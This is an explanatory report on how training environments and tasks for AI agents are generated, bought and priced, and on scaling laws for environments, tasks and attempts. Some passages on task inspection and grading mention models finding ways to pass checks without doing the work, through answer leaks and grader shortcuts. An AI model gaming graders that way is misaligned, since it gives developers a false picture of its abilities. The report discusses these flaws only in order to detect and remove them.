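In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations. They drew ideas from lists of occupations, descriptions of skills and real documents produced by professionals. For each idea, a planner works backwards from the finished product to the information it requires. For example, recommending a supplier of shipping cartons requires a cost comparison, which requires each supplier's prices and the expected demand, and the price may depend on a discount for large orders. The planner records each item, where the solver will find it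 and whether the solver has to work it out. Another agent then retrieves suitable real files and writes whatever is missing.

The files can easily contain errors. For example, a discount file might look sensible but contradict the quantities in the demand forecast. To find such problems, a model attempts the task without seeing the plan and reports anything that prevents it from finishing. A second model then repairs the files, such as by adding a missing freight charge of 15 cents per carton for one supplier. A separate review checks that the repair hasn't done the solver's work, and the pipeline discards tasks it can't fix.

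Zeng and colleagues measured what each part contributed by building about 5,000 tasks in each of three ways. The table shows the share of tasks in which the test solver reported a serious defect:

| Defect | Plan lists only the files | Plan traces each item of information | Traced plan and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files contradict each other | 32.8% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| Files don't support a needed calculation | 24.9% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
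| Necessary evidence is missing | 9.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Answer leaks or a shortcut exists | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The more detailed plan made leaks slightly more common, possibly because it led the pipeline to include in the request results that the solver should have derived. Repair appears to have a large effect, but it targets the same kinds of fault that the test solver reports, so the solver's later reports may overstate the improvement. Training results provide a separate check. The researchers trained the same model on demonstrations from each set, and its rating on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, rose from 1245 to 1293 and then to 1326.

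These tasks have no grader for the finished work. A stronger model attempted each one, and the pipeline removed attempts that were repetitive or lacked a substantial product, but it did not check most attempts for correctness. This filtering is enough for supervised training, and Zeng and colleagues used the tasks only for that.

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a pipeline that produces both tasks and graders. Experts first describe how they do a piece of work. A teacher, for example, might compare students' test answers with a standard answer, group the errors and prepare explanations. Before the task is written, an agent finds real files that suit the workflow, and a model extracts facts from them that a grader could check. The instruction, a hidden solution plan and the grading criteria all come from those facts, so the criteria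 are less likely to require something the files don't support.

WorkForge produced 16,665 tasks in 40 fields, with an average of 42 files and 22 grading criteria each. Programs check exact values, and a model judges qualities such as whether an explanation is adequate. Using both seems worthwhile, since a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations selected by the average of the two scores did better on two benchmarks than models trained on demonstrations selected by either score alone. Workspaces built from real files were also messier, with more than five times as many files as matched workspaces that a model had invented. But experts did little to calibrate the graders, and the method is hard to apply to work whose documents are confidential. Like Zeng and colleagues, the researchers used the tasks only for supervised training.

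For research reports, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, did use criteria of this type as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model browsed the web from a few popular search terms, collected facts that a good answer would have to get right and arranged them in a tree. Only then did it write the question, so the grader came before the task. Each branch of the tree combines the scores below it, which gives partial credit. When a question had no single right answer, a judging model compared the report with a reference report that another model had written. If the judge gives the new report a score of $J_{\text{new}}$ and the reference $J_{\text{ref}}$, the result is

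$$\frac{J_{\text{new}}}{J_{\text{new}} + J_{\text{ref}}}$$

so anything above 0.5 beats the reference. The reference here is only a point of comparison and may itself contain mistakes. Xie and colleagues made about 8,000 tasks in this way.

### Training a model to write tasks

Models already do much of the writing in these pipelines, so a developer can improve the tasks by training the model to write them better. DeepSeek-AI did this for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. It treats a task as a problem, an environment and a system for checking the answer, and rewards the model for difficulty, meaning the task is not trivial, and correctness, meaning there is no critical flaw in any part or in how the parts fit together. Both rewards are needed because a model rewarded only for difficulty could write impossible tasks, and one rewarded only for correctness could write trivial ones.

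Coding tasks then go through several agents:

- **Design.** An agent decides whether a project can run in a container and whether a program could check work on it. It chooses a starting point in the project's history, devises several substantial changes to make and lists what the tests should check.
- **Construction.** Another agent installs the software, writes the tests and the instruction, tries them out and deletes anything that would give away the solution.
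- **Attempts.** Several agents try to solve the task.
- **Inspection.** An independent agent reads the task and the attempts. It looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the instruction and ways to pass without doing the work.
- **Repair.** If the inspection fails, an agent fixes the errors, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard and sends the task back for another inspection.

The projects come from popular GitHub repositories and from coding sessions that employees and partners shared. Unlike the pipeline for DeepSeek-V3.2, this one doesn't need a reported issue with an existing fix, because the designing agent can invent the task. This avoids the low yield of repository mining, but the tasks no longer come with a repair that human maintainers accepted, so confidence in them depends more on the models that attempt and inspect them.

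DeepSeek-AI says the model's ability to construct its own training tasks is only beginning to appear and is "far from perfect". Yet it also says the complete pipeline can mass-produce correct data of controllable difficulty. Both may be true if the other agents catch most of the writer's mistakes. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives no defect rate before or after inspection, so readers can't tell how many bad tasks get through.

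*IQuest-Q1* (2026), from the developer IQuest Research, describes a similar process. Each task's grader must pass a reference solution and fail a solution that does nothing, and an agent repairs tasks whose parts are inconsistent. The pipeline uses repeated attempts to measure how hard each task is. If a task is too easy, the pipeline adds constraints or requires further skills, then validates it again. Two developers have settled on much the same loop, which suggests that they found single-pass generation too unreliable, but is not evidence of how good the surviving tasks are.

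DeepSeek-AI's pipeline also keeps auditing tasks after they enter use, based on the attempts from each new training run. A more capable model may try a different approach and expose a flaw that no earlier model ran into.

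## Who builds environments, and what do they cost?

DeepSeek-AI built its task pipeline itself, but many developers also buy environments and tasks from other companies. Few of these deals are public. The best account of them comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. Nine people were interviewed on calls and another nine answered in writing. They worked at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories and "neolabs", a term for newer and usually smaller AI developers. The article quotes them by role rather than by name, and some of its prices come from only one or two people. The interviews show roughly what insiders were paying, but they can't establish a market average.

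### The suppliers

Model developers have their own teams that build environments, and one founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Building in-house avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps training priorities confidential. For some subjects, such as AI research, the developer's own staff are the experts. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI was building a team to manage human experts directly, and that its contractors work through a private platform called Feather.

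Specialist start-ups sell environments as their main product. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them in January 2026, almost all at the seed stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some build replicas of websites, while others, including Mechanize, focus on software engineering. Demand for coding environments was so high that, Kourabi and Patel believe, buyers were acquiring failed start-ups just for their private code. Some of the newer environments imitate an entire company. Bespoke Labs, which had raised $40 million by July 2026, simulates large codebases along with the logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads around them, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

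Older firms such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Their advantage is that they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it. As one founder put it, "they have the guys". Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment tool. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

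These firms also hold sensitive information, because a developer's orders reveal what it is trying to improve. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but several laboratories mostly stopped hiring it after Meta absorbed much of the company. Kourabi and Patel attribute this to fear that Meta would learn which data its competitors wanted most.

Software companies know their own products better than anyone who copies them. Barber and Denain point to partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners probably help build environments or tasks, but they don't know the terms. Google already owns widely used email, document and spreadsheet programs, so it has less need for partners or copies. Other companies are hostile to agents. Amazon sued the AI search company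 Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most agents from its site, so the practical way to train a model on that kind of shopping is to use a copy of the site.

The large buyers also purchase environments in different ways. Anthropic is often a start-up's first customer, and Kourabi and Patel estimate that it was working with more than a dozen environment companies. They think it wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. Managing so many is a burden, which may be why Anthropic requires most of them to use particular software frameworks. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams make many of the purchases.

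### What a task or an environment costs

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software engineering task | Up to about $20,000, but rarely |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed on the usual price range for a task. The price of a simple website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the $300,000 figure comes from one interviewee.

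The gap between the two kinds of copy partly reflects how much of the original product works in the copy. A researcher at one laboratory complained that most people have an AI model write a buggy website, which is useless for training. If a button does nothing in the copy, a model may learn to avoid that button even though it works in the real product.

A developer can spread the cost of a good copy over many tasks and several generations of models. If a copy supports 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. Writing those tasks, at $200 to $2,000 each, would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, which can be more than the cost of building the software. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, according to Kourabi and Patel, but even 500 at $20,000 each would cost only $10 million.

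Exclusivity affects the price more than most product features do. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A start-up with three possible customers therefore earns more from one exclusive sale than from selling the same environment to all three. The buyer pays more to keep the environment from its competitors, so two laboratories may each pay for separate copies of the same website.

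### How much developers spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A later estimate of actual spending is much lower. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (January 2026), Wing VC estimated that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and it expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic started at $90 million, fivefold growth would bring its spending to only $450 million. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs and has a reason to make the market look large, so its low figure is hard to dismiss. However, The Information's figure may have covered more kinds of work.

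Even $1 billion a year on environments would be small next to the cost of computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which drew on the company's filing to go public. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 6% of the annual expense, which presumably also includes running models for customers.

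Suppliers' revenue shows how quickly the wider market has grown. The Information obtained a Mercor financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarizes its report in Chinese. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or about $560 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. By June, Mercor's monthly revenue had reached a rate of $2 billion a year.

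Investors expect the growth to continue. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge was already close to $1 billion in annualized revenue in January. Innodata, a much smaller, publicly traded supplier, had third-quarter revenue of $95.6 million, up 53% from a year earlier, according to Trader-Zeitung's *Präzisionsdaten für die Robotik! Innodatas Sprung in die physische Intelligenz!* (2026).

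All of these totals include work other than environments. Mercor also pays lawyers, doctors and other professionals to evaluate models' answers, and Innodata supplies data for robotics. Still, the totals show that model developers already buy enough human expertise to make The Information's figure plausible, whether or not Anthropic spent the money.

Relying on so few customers is risky for the suppliers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. Mercor now also sells evaluation and training services to ordinary businesses, and expects foundation-model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

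### Do cheap tasks waste computing power?

The price of a task is only part of what it costs to use, because the model has to attempt it many times and each attempt uses compute. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that cheap tasks are therefore a false economy. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully built environments, so it benefits if buyers agree.

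Their calculation assumes that one attempt at a task uses 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output, an attempt costs $7.50 and a group of 64 attempts costs $480. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, including experimental ones, the total is $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a poor task wastes much of that $2,400.

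The $2,400 was a forecast for about a year ahead. Erdil and colleagues made it in August 2025, when, in their experience, attempts at frontier tasks used about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over the life of a task. They also took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but the training run described earlier used 16 attempts per question, which would reduce the forecast to $600.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, estimates that a long attempt at a hard software task costs only $0.10 to $1. At that rate, the same 320 attempts would cost $32 to $320. Greenblatt expects developers to train on many smaller tasks that need less reasoning, and notes that the price charged to customers could easily be three times the developer's computing cost. How much that difference matters depends on whether computing power is scarce. A company that could sell every token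 gives up the full $15 per million when it uses its chips for training, but a company with idle chips gives up much less. Greenblatt accepts that the two estimates are closer for the hardest software tasks.

The choice between them largely decides whether cheap tasks are wasteful. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $200 or a better one for $2,000, and either will use the same amount of computing. If C is the lifetime compute cost in dollars, the better task costs

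$$\frac{2000 + C}{200 + C}$$

times as much in total, so the model has to learn at least that many times as much from it to justify the price.

| Assumptions | Cost per attempt | Compute over 5 uses | How much more useful the $2,000 task must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens, groups of 64 | $7.50 | $2,400 | 1.7 times |
| 500,000 tokens, groups of 16 | $7.50 | $600 | 3.3 times |
| 100,000 tokens, groups of 64 | $1.50 | $480 | 3.6 times |
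| Greenblatt's upper figure, groups of 64 | $1.00 | $320 | 4.5 times |
| Greenblatt's lower figure, groups of 64 | $0.10 | $32 | 8.8 times |

At $2,400, a modest improvement in quality pays for itself, so the argument against cheap tasks is strong. At $32, the developer would usually do better to buy more cheap tasks and discard the bad ones. It can also drop a task before finishing all 320 attempts if the first few groups produce only failures, though a task with a faulty grader may produce a normal-looking mix of scores and stay in use.

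Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from automatically generated ones. The prices that Barber and Denain heard some months later were mostly lower, and DeepSeek-AI and Qwen used pipelines that generate tasks automatically. Those pipelines weaken the assumption that quality requires expensive handwork, but they don't refute the economic argument, since a cheap task can also be a good one.

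### Why checking the work is the hard part

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the main bottleneck was managing them and controlling quality. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, though being in the network doesn't guarantee that an expert is available or good at writing tasks.

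An accountant may know how to reconcile two ledgers and still write a poor task about it, for example by overlooking a shortcut that the grader would reward. One founder said that making a grader robust took "many many iterations". Knowledge of the subject and skill at prompting models mattered more for writing tasks than a background in machine learning. A neolab researcher suggested that heavy users of coding agents might be better than AI researchers at judging which tasks are hard for models.

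Supervisors also have to work out whether contractors did the work themselves. A neolab researcher also said that people able to oversee the process were hard to find, and worried that contractors might have a language model write their tasks. A task written this way can look professional, so the reviewer may have to solve it to discover that a figure is missing. If reviewing a task takes as much expertise and time as writing it, hiring more writers lengthens the queue for review.

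Testing a task on a model helps, but doesn't remove the need for people. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model never succeeds, a second expert can check that the task is possible by solving it without seeing the answer, but that means paying for more expert time. Computing can also be expensive. At Mechanize's forecast prices, 64 test attempts would cost $480, more than twice the price of a $200 task. On Greenblatt's figures, they would cost between $6.40 and $64.

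Mercor's accounts show that it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, the experts who do the work. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that builds tasks in-house can save that third of the price, but it has to recruit, supervise and check the experts itself.

Buyers and sellers both described this bottleneck to Barber and Denain, so it is unlikely to be just a sales pitch for expensive suppliers. It also limits how quickly more spending can produce usable tasks. Greenblatt expects spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on reinforcement learning compute, partly because an established industry supplies computing power, while task-building is hard to expand quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks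 at the quality its customers required.

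## How much do more tasks and more environments improve a model?

A developer with a fixed budget can build new environments, write more tasks for the ones it has, or let the model attempt the same tasks more often. Researchers have called all three "environment scaling", which makes their results hard to compare. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) propose calling them environment scaling, task scaling and trajectory scaling.

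Suppose a model is training in a copy of a spreadsheet program. Letting it total the March sales 16 times instead of eight is trajectory scaling, asking it to chart sales by region as well is task scaling, and adding a copy of an email program is environment scaling. Under their definition, an environment is new only if it changes what the model can do or observe, so rewriting the spreadsheet's code without changing either doesn't create a new environment.

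Adding environments usually adds tasks and attempts too, so an experiment that doesn't control for them can't show which of the three helped.

### A controlled comparison

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the three quantities separately. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, mostly with GRPO, on mathematics with a Python interpreter, software repair, websites, everyday apps and simulated household chores. They counted an environment as new if it differed in its tools, the structure of its stored data, the rules for how actions change that data, or the interface to the grader. In mathematics, for example, one interpreter remembers variables between calls, another forgets them, and a third cuts off printed output at 200 characters, so the model has to read long results in pieces.

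The mathematics experiments with the 8B model used 8 to 256 environments, 320 to 10,240 tasks, and 1 to 32 attempts per task-environment pair. When one quantity varied, the other two were fixed at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or eight attempts. Many tasks could run in any of several environments, so every run in the environment comparison could use the same tasks. Each of those runs had 1,000 updates and about two million attempts, so a model with more environments got less practice in each one.

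The researchers converted the success rate $p$ on held-out tests into a loss, $L = -\ln p$, so that they could fit the kind of curve that describes pretraining. A success rate of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, and 50% gives 0.69. Leaving out a small correction for interactions, the fitted law is

$$L = L_\infty + B\,D_E^{-0.41} + A\,D_T^{-0.26} + C\,D_\tau^{-0.11}$$

where $D_E$ is the number of environments, $D_T$ the number of tasks and $D_\tau$ the number of attempts per pairing. $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants. $L_\infty$ is a floor of about 0.10 that more data doesn't remove, equivalent to a success rate of about 90%.

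The loss has a separate reducible term for each quantity, which is the part that increasing that quantity can remove. Doubling the number of environments cuts the environment term by about 25%, since $2^{-0.41} \approx 0.75$.

| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in its term from doubling | Increase needed to halve its term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | About 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | About 14 times |
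| Attempts per pairing | 0.11 | 7% | About 540 times |

Extra attempts also used more computing power than the other two changes. When the researchers matched the computing power, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07. Their explanation is that once a group has enough attempts to estimate each one's advantage, more attempts mainly make that estimate less noisy. Giving feedback at several points during an attempt, not just at the end, helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts.

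He and colleagues found the same order of exponents in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain that they report. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had exponents of 0.36, 0.23 and 0.09. The researchers present the order as their finding and the exact values as specific to their experiments.

However, some of their published success rates fit the law poorly. Before the main experiments, they ran a preliminary test on the 8B model to find values beyond which more data made little difference:

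| Eightfold increase | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 512 environments | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| 2,600 to 20,500 tasks | 27.9% | 31.2% |
| 4 to 32 attempts | 28.6% | 31.2% |

The three gains are nearly the same size. With the published constant for environments, $B = 3.39$, the law predicts that going from 64 to 512 environments lowers the loss by 0.35. That would raise success from 28.1% to about 40%, rather than the reported 31.5%. The test was meant to reach the flat part of each curve, but the fitted law covers much of the same range, so the test and the law are hard to reconcile. The runs also can't have been perfectly matched. Eight environments and 10,240 tasks allow only 81,920 pairings, but each run used 256,000, so the runs with few environments must have repeated some pairings.

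### New worlds and new versions of old ones

A further experiment gives better evidence for variety, because its result is visible in the success rates without fitting a curve. He and colleagues separated three kinds of variation that developers might all count as new environments:

- **World:** a different repository, app or website, with its own data.
- **Structure:** different tools, rules or grader interfaces around the same world.
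- **Content:** a different random seed or starting state, with everything else the same.

They kept the total at 64 environments and replaced versions of the same world with new worlds. Tasks, attempts and computing power also stayed the same.

| Worlds and versions of each | Software repair | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world, 64 versions | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 worlds, 32 versions | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
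| 4 worlds, 16 versions | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 worlds, 8 versions | 26.1% | 36.5% | Not tested |

The software tests used repositories absent from training, and the app tests included unseen apps. The website tests reused the five training sites, so part of the improvement on those tests may come from familiarity with the sites.

Across these domains, the fitted exponent was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structure. Doubling the number of worlds cuts the worlds term by about 26%, and doubling the number of structural versions cuts the structure term by about 18%. The exponent for tasks was between 0.24 and 0.27, too close to the structure exponent to distinguish the two. The advantage of environments over tasks in these domains therefore comes from new worlds. Replacing the test runner or the file editor around the same repository helps about as much as writing more tasks for it.

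Mathematics has only one world, the Python interpreter, so its exponent of 0.41 describes structural variety alone. He and colleagues suggest that structure matters more there because the model can't learn to generalize from a variety of worlds.

New content in the same world had an exponent of only 0.07, so doubling it cuts its term by about 5%. That is a reason not to count every random seed as an environment. The measurement comes from mathematics, though, where a new starting state does little to change how the model uses Python. A new starting state may matter more in an app whose database the model has to search.

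The world exponent was also estimated from few worlds. The main comparison used between one and eight, and a separate test on software used up to 11 repositories. The gains were already shrinking over that range, partly because each step also halved the number of versions per world. These experiments are good evidence that eight repositories are better than one, but they provide little evidence about the effect of going from 1,000 to 2,000.

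### Why extra tasks do little when environments are few

He and colleagues also varied environments and tasks together. When there were few environments, adding tasks produced almost no gain. More tasks give the model new goals, but it still uses the same tools and gets the same kinds of response. It can learn habits that work only in those environments, such as relying on an interpreter to keep variables in memory, and more tasks in the same interpreter won't correct them. Those habits limit its score on tests that use different tools, however many goals it has practised.

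A larger study supports this for big task collections but not for small ones. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had a model write 64 apps, such as shops and fitness trackers, with 10,472 tools in total. They trained 849 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on different selections from 458,752 tasks. Reinforcement learning for every selection would have cost too much, so the models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts.

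With a total of 64 to 512 tasks, the 9B model did best when they all came from eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upwards, it did best with all 64 apps. The researchers suggest that concentrated practice helps at first because the model gets to know a small set of tools and data well. A developer with only 500 tasks might therefore get a worse model by spreading them across many apps. With thousands of tasks, the variety of tools limits improvement, and performance levelled off much lower with eight apps than with 64.

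Their scaling law expresses this as a ceiling multiplied by progress towards it:

$$P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here $P$ is a score from 0, the level before training, to 1, the best level any of the trained models reached. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $c_0$, $c_A$, $b_0$, $b_T$ and $\nu$ are fitted constants. The first factor is the ceiling, which rises with the number of apps $A$, the number of different starting databases for each instruction $S$, and the amount of irrelevant data in each database $D$. The second factor depends on $T$, the number of tasks per app, and determines how close the model gets to the ceiling.

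Szot and colleagues fitted this law to the three quarters of runs that used the least computing power, then used it to predict the rest. The average error was 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.17 for a law based only on the total number of tasks. Predicting runs left out of the fit is a stronger test than matching runs included in it, although all the runs came from one pipeline.

The role of databases in this law conflicts with He and colleagues' low exponent for content. Above about 500 tasks, the 9B model learned more when each instruction came with two different databases than when every task had a new instruction. Above about 4,000 tasks, it did best with four databases per instruction. Finding the right records was a large part of these tasks, so a new database could change the work even when the instruction stayed the same. Developers probably can't judge the value of fresh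 content without considering what the model has to do with it.

More tasks in the same apps can also help a great deal. After training on 32,768 well-chosen tasks from all 64 apps, the 4B model scored 45.0% on the harder part of AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps. Training on the full collection from the same 64 apps raised the score to 66.4%, but that collection was 14 times as large and the model made four passes through it.

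### How much synthetic data is too much

Real environments are scarce, so developers want to know how many synthetic ones they can mix in before a model gets worse. He and colleagues trained the 8B model on mathematics with 13 mixtures, ranging from no synthetic items to 25 for each real one. The success rate rose at first as the synthetic share grew, then declined. They defined the critical ratio as the ratio of synthetic to real items at which the success rate had fallen to 95% of the rate with real data alone.

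| Synthetic item | Best ratio of synthetic to real | Critical ratio | Synthetic share at the critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 2.4 | 9.4 | 90% |
| Tasks | 1.1 | 3.4 | 77% |
| Attempts | 0.4 | 1.4 | 58% |

Each row comes from one method of generating data. Other methods gave critical ratios of 6.2 to 8.1 for environments, about 3 for tasks and 1.2 to 1.7 for attempts, so the order doesn't depend on a single method.

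The researchers explain the order by how much the outside world constrains each item. A synthetic environment is a program, and an interpreter runs it at every step, which exposes many of its errors. A synthetic task has a weaker check, namely whether a grader can score the result. Attempts that a model generates for its own training mostly reflect its existing behavior, and training on them can reinforce its mistakes. In support of this, He and colleagues found that synthetic attempts drifted away from real ones fastest as their share grew, and synthetic environments most slowly.

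The exact ratios are less certain. The stated method replaces real items with synthetic ones, keeping the total amount of data fixed. The researchers also estimate that a synthetic environment is worth 0.71 of a real one in an equal mixture. If both were true, replacing real environments should lower success from the start, but measured success rises at first, so it is unclear whether a ratio of 9.4 applies to replacing real environments or adding to them. It is also unclear what the "real" tasks were, because the mathematics problems used for training were themselves synthetic.

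These ratios compare training only on synthetic environments with training on real data, which a developer may not have. They don't imply that training only on synthetic environments leaves a model worse than it started. *Agent-World* and the 64 apps of Szot and colleagues both greatly improved the starting model with tasks that models had written.

### Spending a fixed budget

He and colleagues combined their scaling law with the cost of each kind of data to find the best way to divide a budget. They calculated that doubling the computing budget should mean using about 27% more environments, 21% more tasks, 9% more attempts per pairing and a 20% larger model.

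To test this, they fitted the rule on 4B and 8B models with small budgets, then used it to plan a 14B run with four times the largest of those budgets. The plan was to use 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% and measured 51.3%, averaged over three runs.

Two other ways of using the same budget did worse. One followed a rule adapted from pretraining that treats all three kinds of data as one quantity, and it reached 47.3%. The other used almost the whole budget on attempts and reached 42.9%, but it was easy to beat because it kept the model and the numbers of environments and tasks small. With the smaller budgets, all three approaches scored within about one percentage point of each other.

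The accurate prediction is encouraging, but it is a single test on mathematics. The generator could produce only 384 distinct structures, so the researchers created the other 116 environments by combining existing structures with different worlds. Once a generator has produced all the structures it can, a developer that wants more variety has to design new features.

Prices can also change the recommendation. Generating an environment cost $4.10, about 23 times the $0.18 for a task. Outside mathematics, structural versions and tasks have similar exponents, so tasks give more improvement per dollar. New worlds remain the best purchase up to about $40 each, though the researchers accept that a repository with working tests may well cost more.

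That threshold can't apply directly to the commercial market described earlier, where a simple website copy costs about $20,000 and a task between $200 and $2,000. Relative to the price of a task, though, the website copy is less expensive than the $40 world. It costs as much as 10 to 100 tasks, while the $40 world costs as much as about 220 synthetic tasks.

### Longer curves from other pipelines

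*Agent-World* tested far more environments than He and colleagues did, but with fewer controls. It trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments, then tested them on database work, web search, conversations with several requests, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

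The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which added 10 points to the average of four tests, half of the total increase. The starting scores are those of the original Qwen3-8B model, so the increase also includes the benefit of being trained on tool use at all. *Agent-World* doesn't state whether the number of tasks or the amount of training stayed the same. Its curve shows what a larger collection of environments and tasks can achieve, but we can't use it to estimate an exponent for environments alone.

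The measured improvement also depends on the choice of tests. The finished 8B model scored 19.1% on the database test, which is part of a benchmark called MCP-Mark. On the same benchmark's tests of GitHub, the note-taking app Notion and browser control, it scored 4.4%, 3.6% and 4.0%, so a curve drawn from those three tests would have been almost flat.

*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much shorter curve, using a pipeline that built 85 environments. The researchers trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 and 85 environments, using demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. All three models scored higher on a test of multi-step tool use with each increase in environments. The second gain was smaller than the first, which the researchers interpret as diminishing returns.

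This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the first step added 25 environments and the second added only ten. If every environment were equally useful, the second gain would still be only 40% as large as the first. The curve also covers less than one doubling in the number of environments.

EnvFactory is more informative as a warning against comparing counts from different pipelines. Xu and colleagues compared their 4B model with models trained on two other collections and averaged the scores over several benchmarks:

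| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8% |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6% |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5% |

The fewer environments a collection had, the higher its model scored. The training methods also differed, so the table doesn't prove that EnvFactory's environments were better. It does show that the number of environments is a poor guide to how much a collection will improve a model.

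In some collections, additional environments help nearly as much as the earlier ones did. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes training a model to reconstruct whole software repositories. The score on NL2Repo, a test of that skill, rose from 23.8% without these environments to 36.5% with 3,000 and 46.4% with 5,577. The gain averaged 4.2 points per thousand environments up to 3,000 and 3.8 points per thousand after that. However, the training closely resembled the test, and each new repository presumably brought its own task.

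*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports that training on 50 environments raised a 4B model's average reasoning score from 49.2 to 50.2, while training on 300 raised it only to 50.4. Each environment generates just one type of problem. Combining environments to create multi-part problems raised the score to 50.8 with the same 50 environments and 51.9 with all 300. Developers can therefore get more variety from existing environments, at least when those environments are small enough to combine.

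The number of environments at which gains start to shrink evidently varies a great deal, depending on how much the environments differ from one another and how closely they resemble the test. A puzzle generator and a software repository each count as one environment, but a model can learn far more from the repository.

### From small models to frontier training

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The main comparisons by He and colleagues use models with up to 14 billion parameters. All their training runs together took about 61,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $150,000 at the $2.50 an hour they assume.

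It is unclear whether variety matters more or less as models grow. Szot and colleagues compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One set used 32 apps, while the more varied set had fewer instructions but more apps, databases and irrelevant data. The table shows the more varied set's advantage in percentage points.

| Test | 4B model | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder part | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
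| BFCL, multi-step tool use | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ASTRA-Bench, personal assistance | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

As the model got larger, the benefit shrank on the first two tests, perhaps because the 27B model was already better at using unfamiliar tools, but it grew on the third. A frontier model has also trained on many more environments than these models had, so adding another shop or calendar may improve it very little. Adding an unfamiliar kind of work might still improve it a lot, but a law based only on the number of environments predicts the same gain from either addition.

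The same proportional reduction in reducible loss also raises the success rate less for a model that already does well. Suppose all the reducible loss comes from the environment term and the floor is 0.10. Doubling the environments would raise a success rate of 20% to about 29%, but a success rate of 80% to only about 82%. Harder tests leave more room for improvement, but their floor and exponent may be different.

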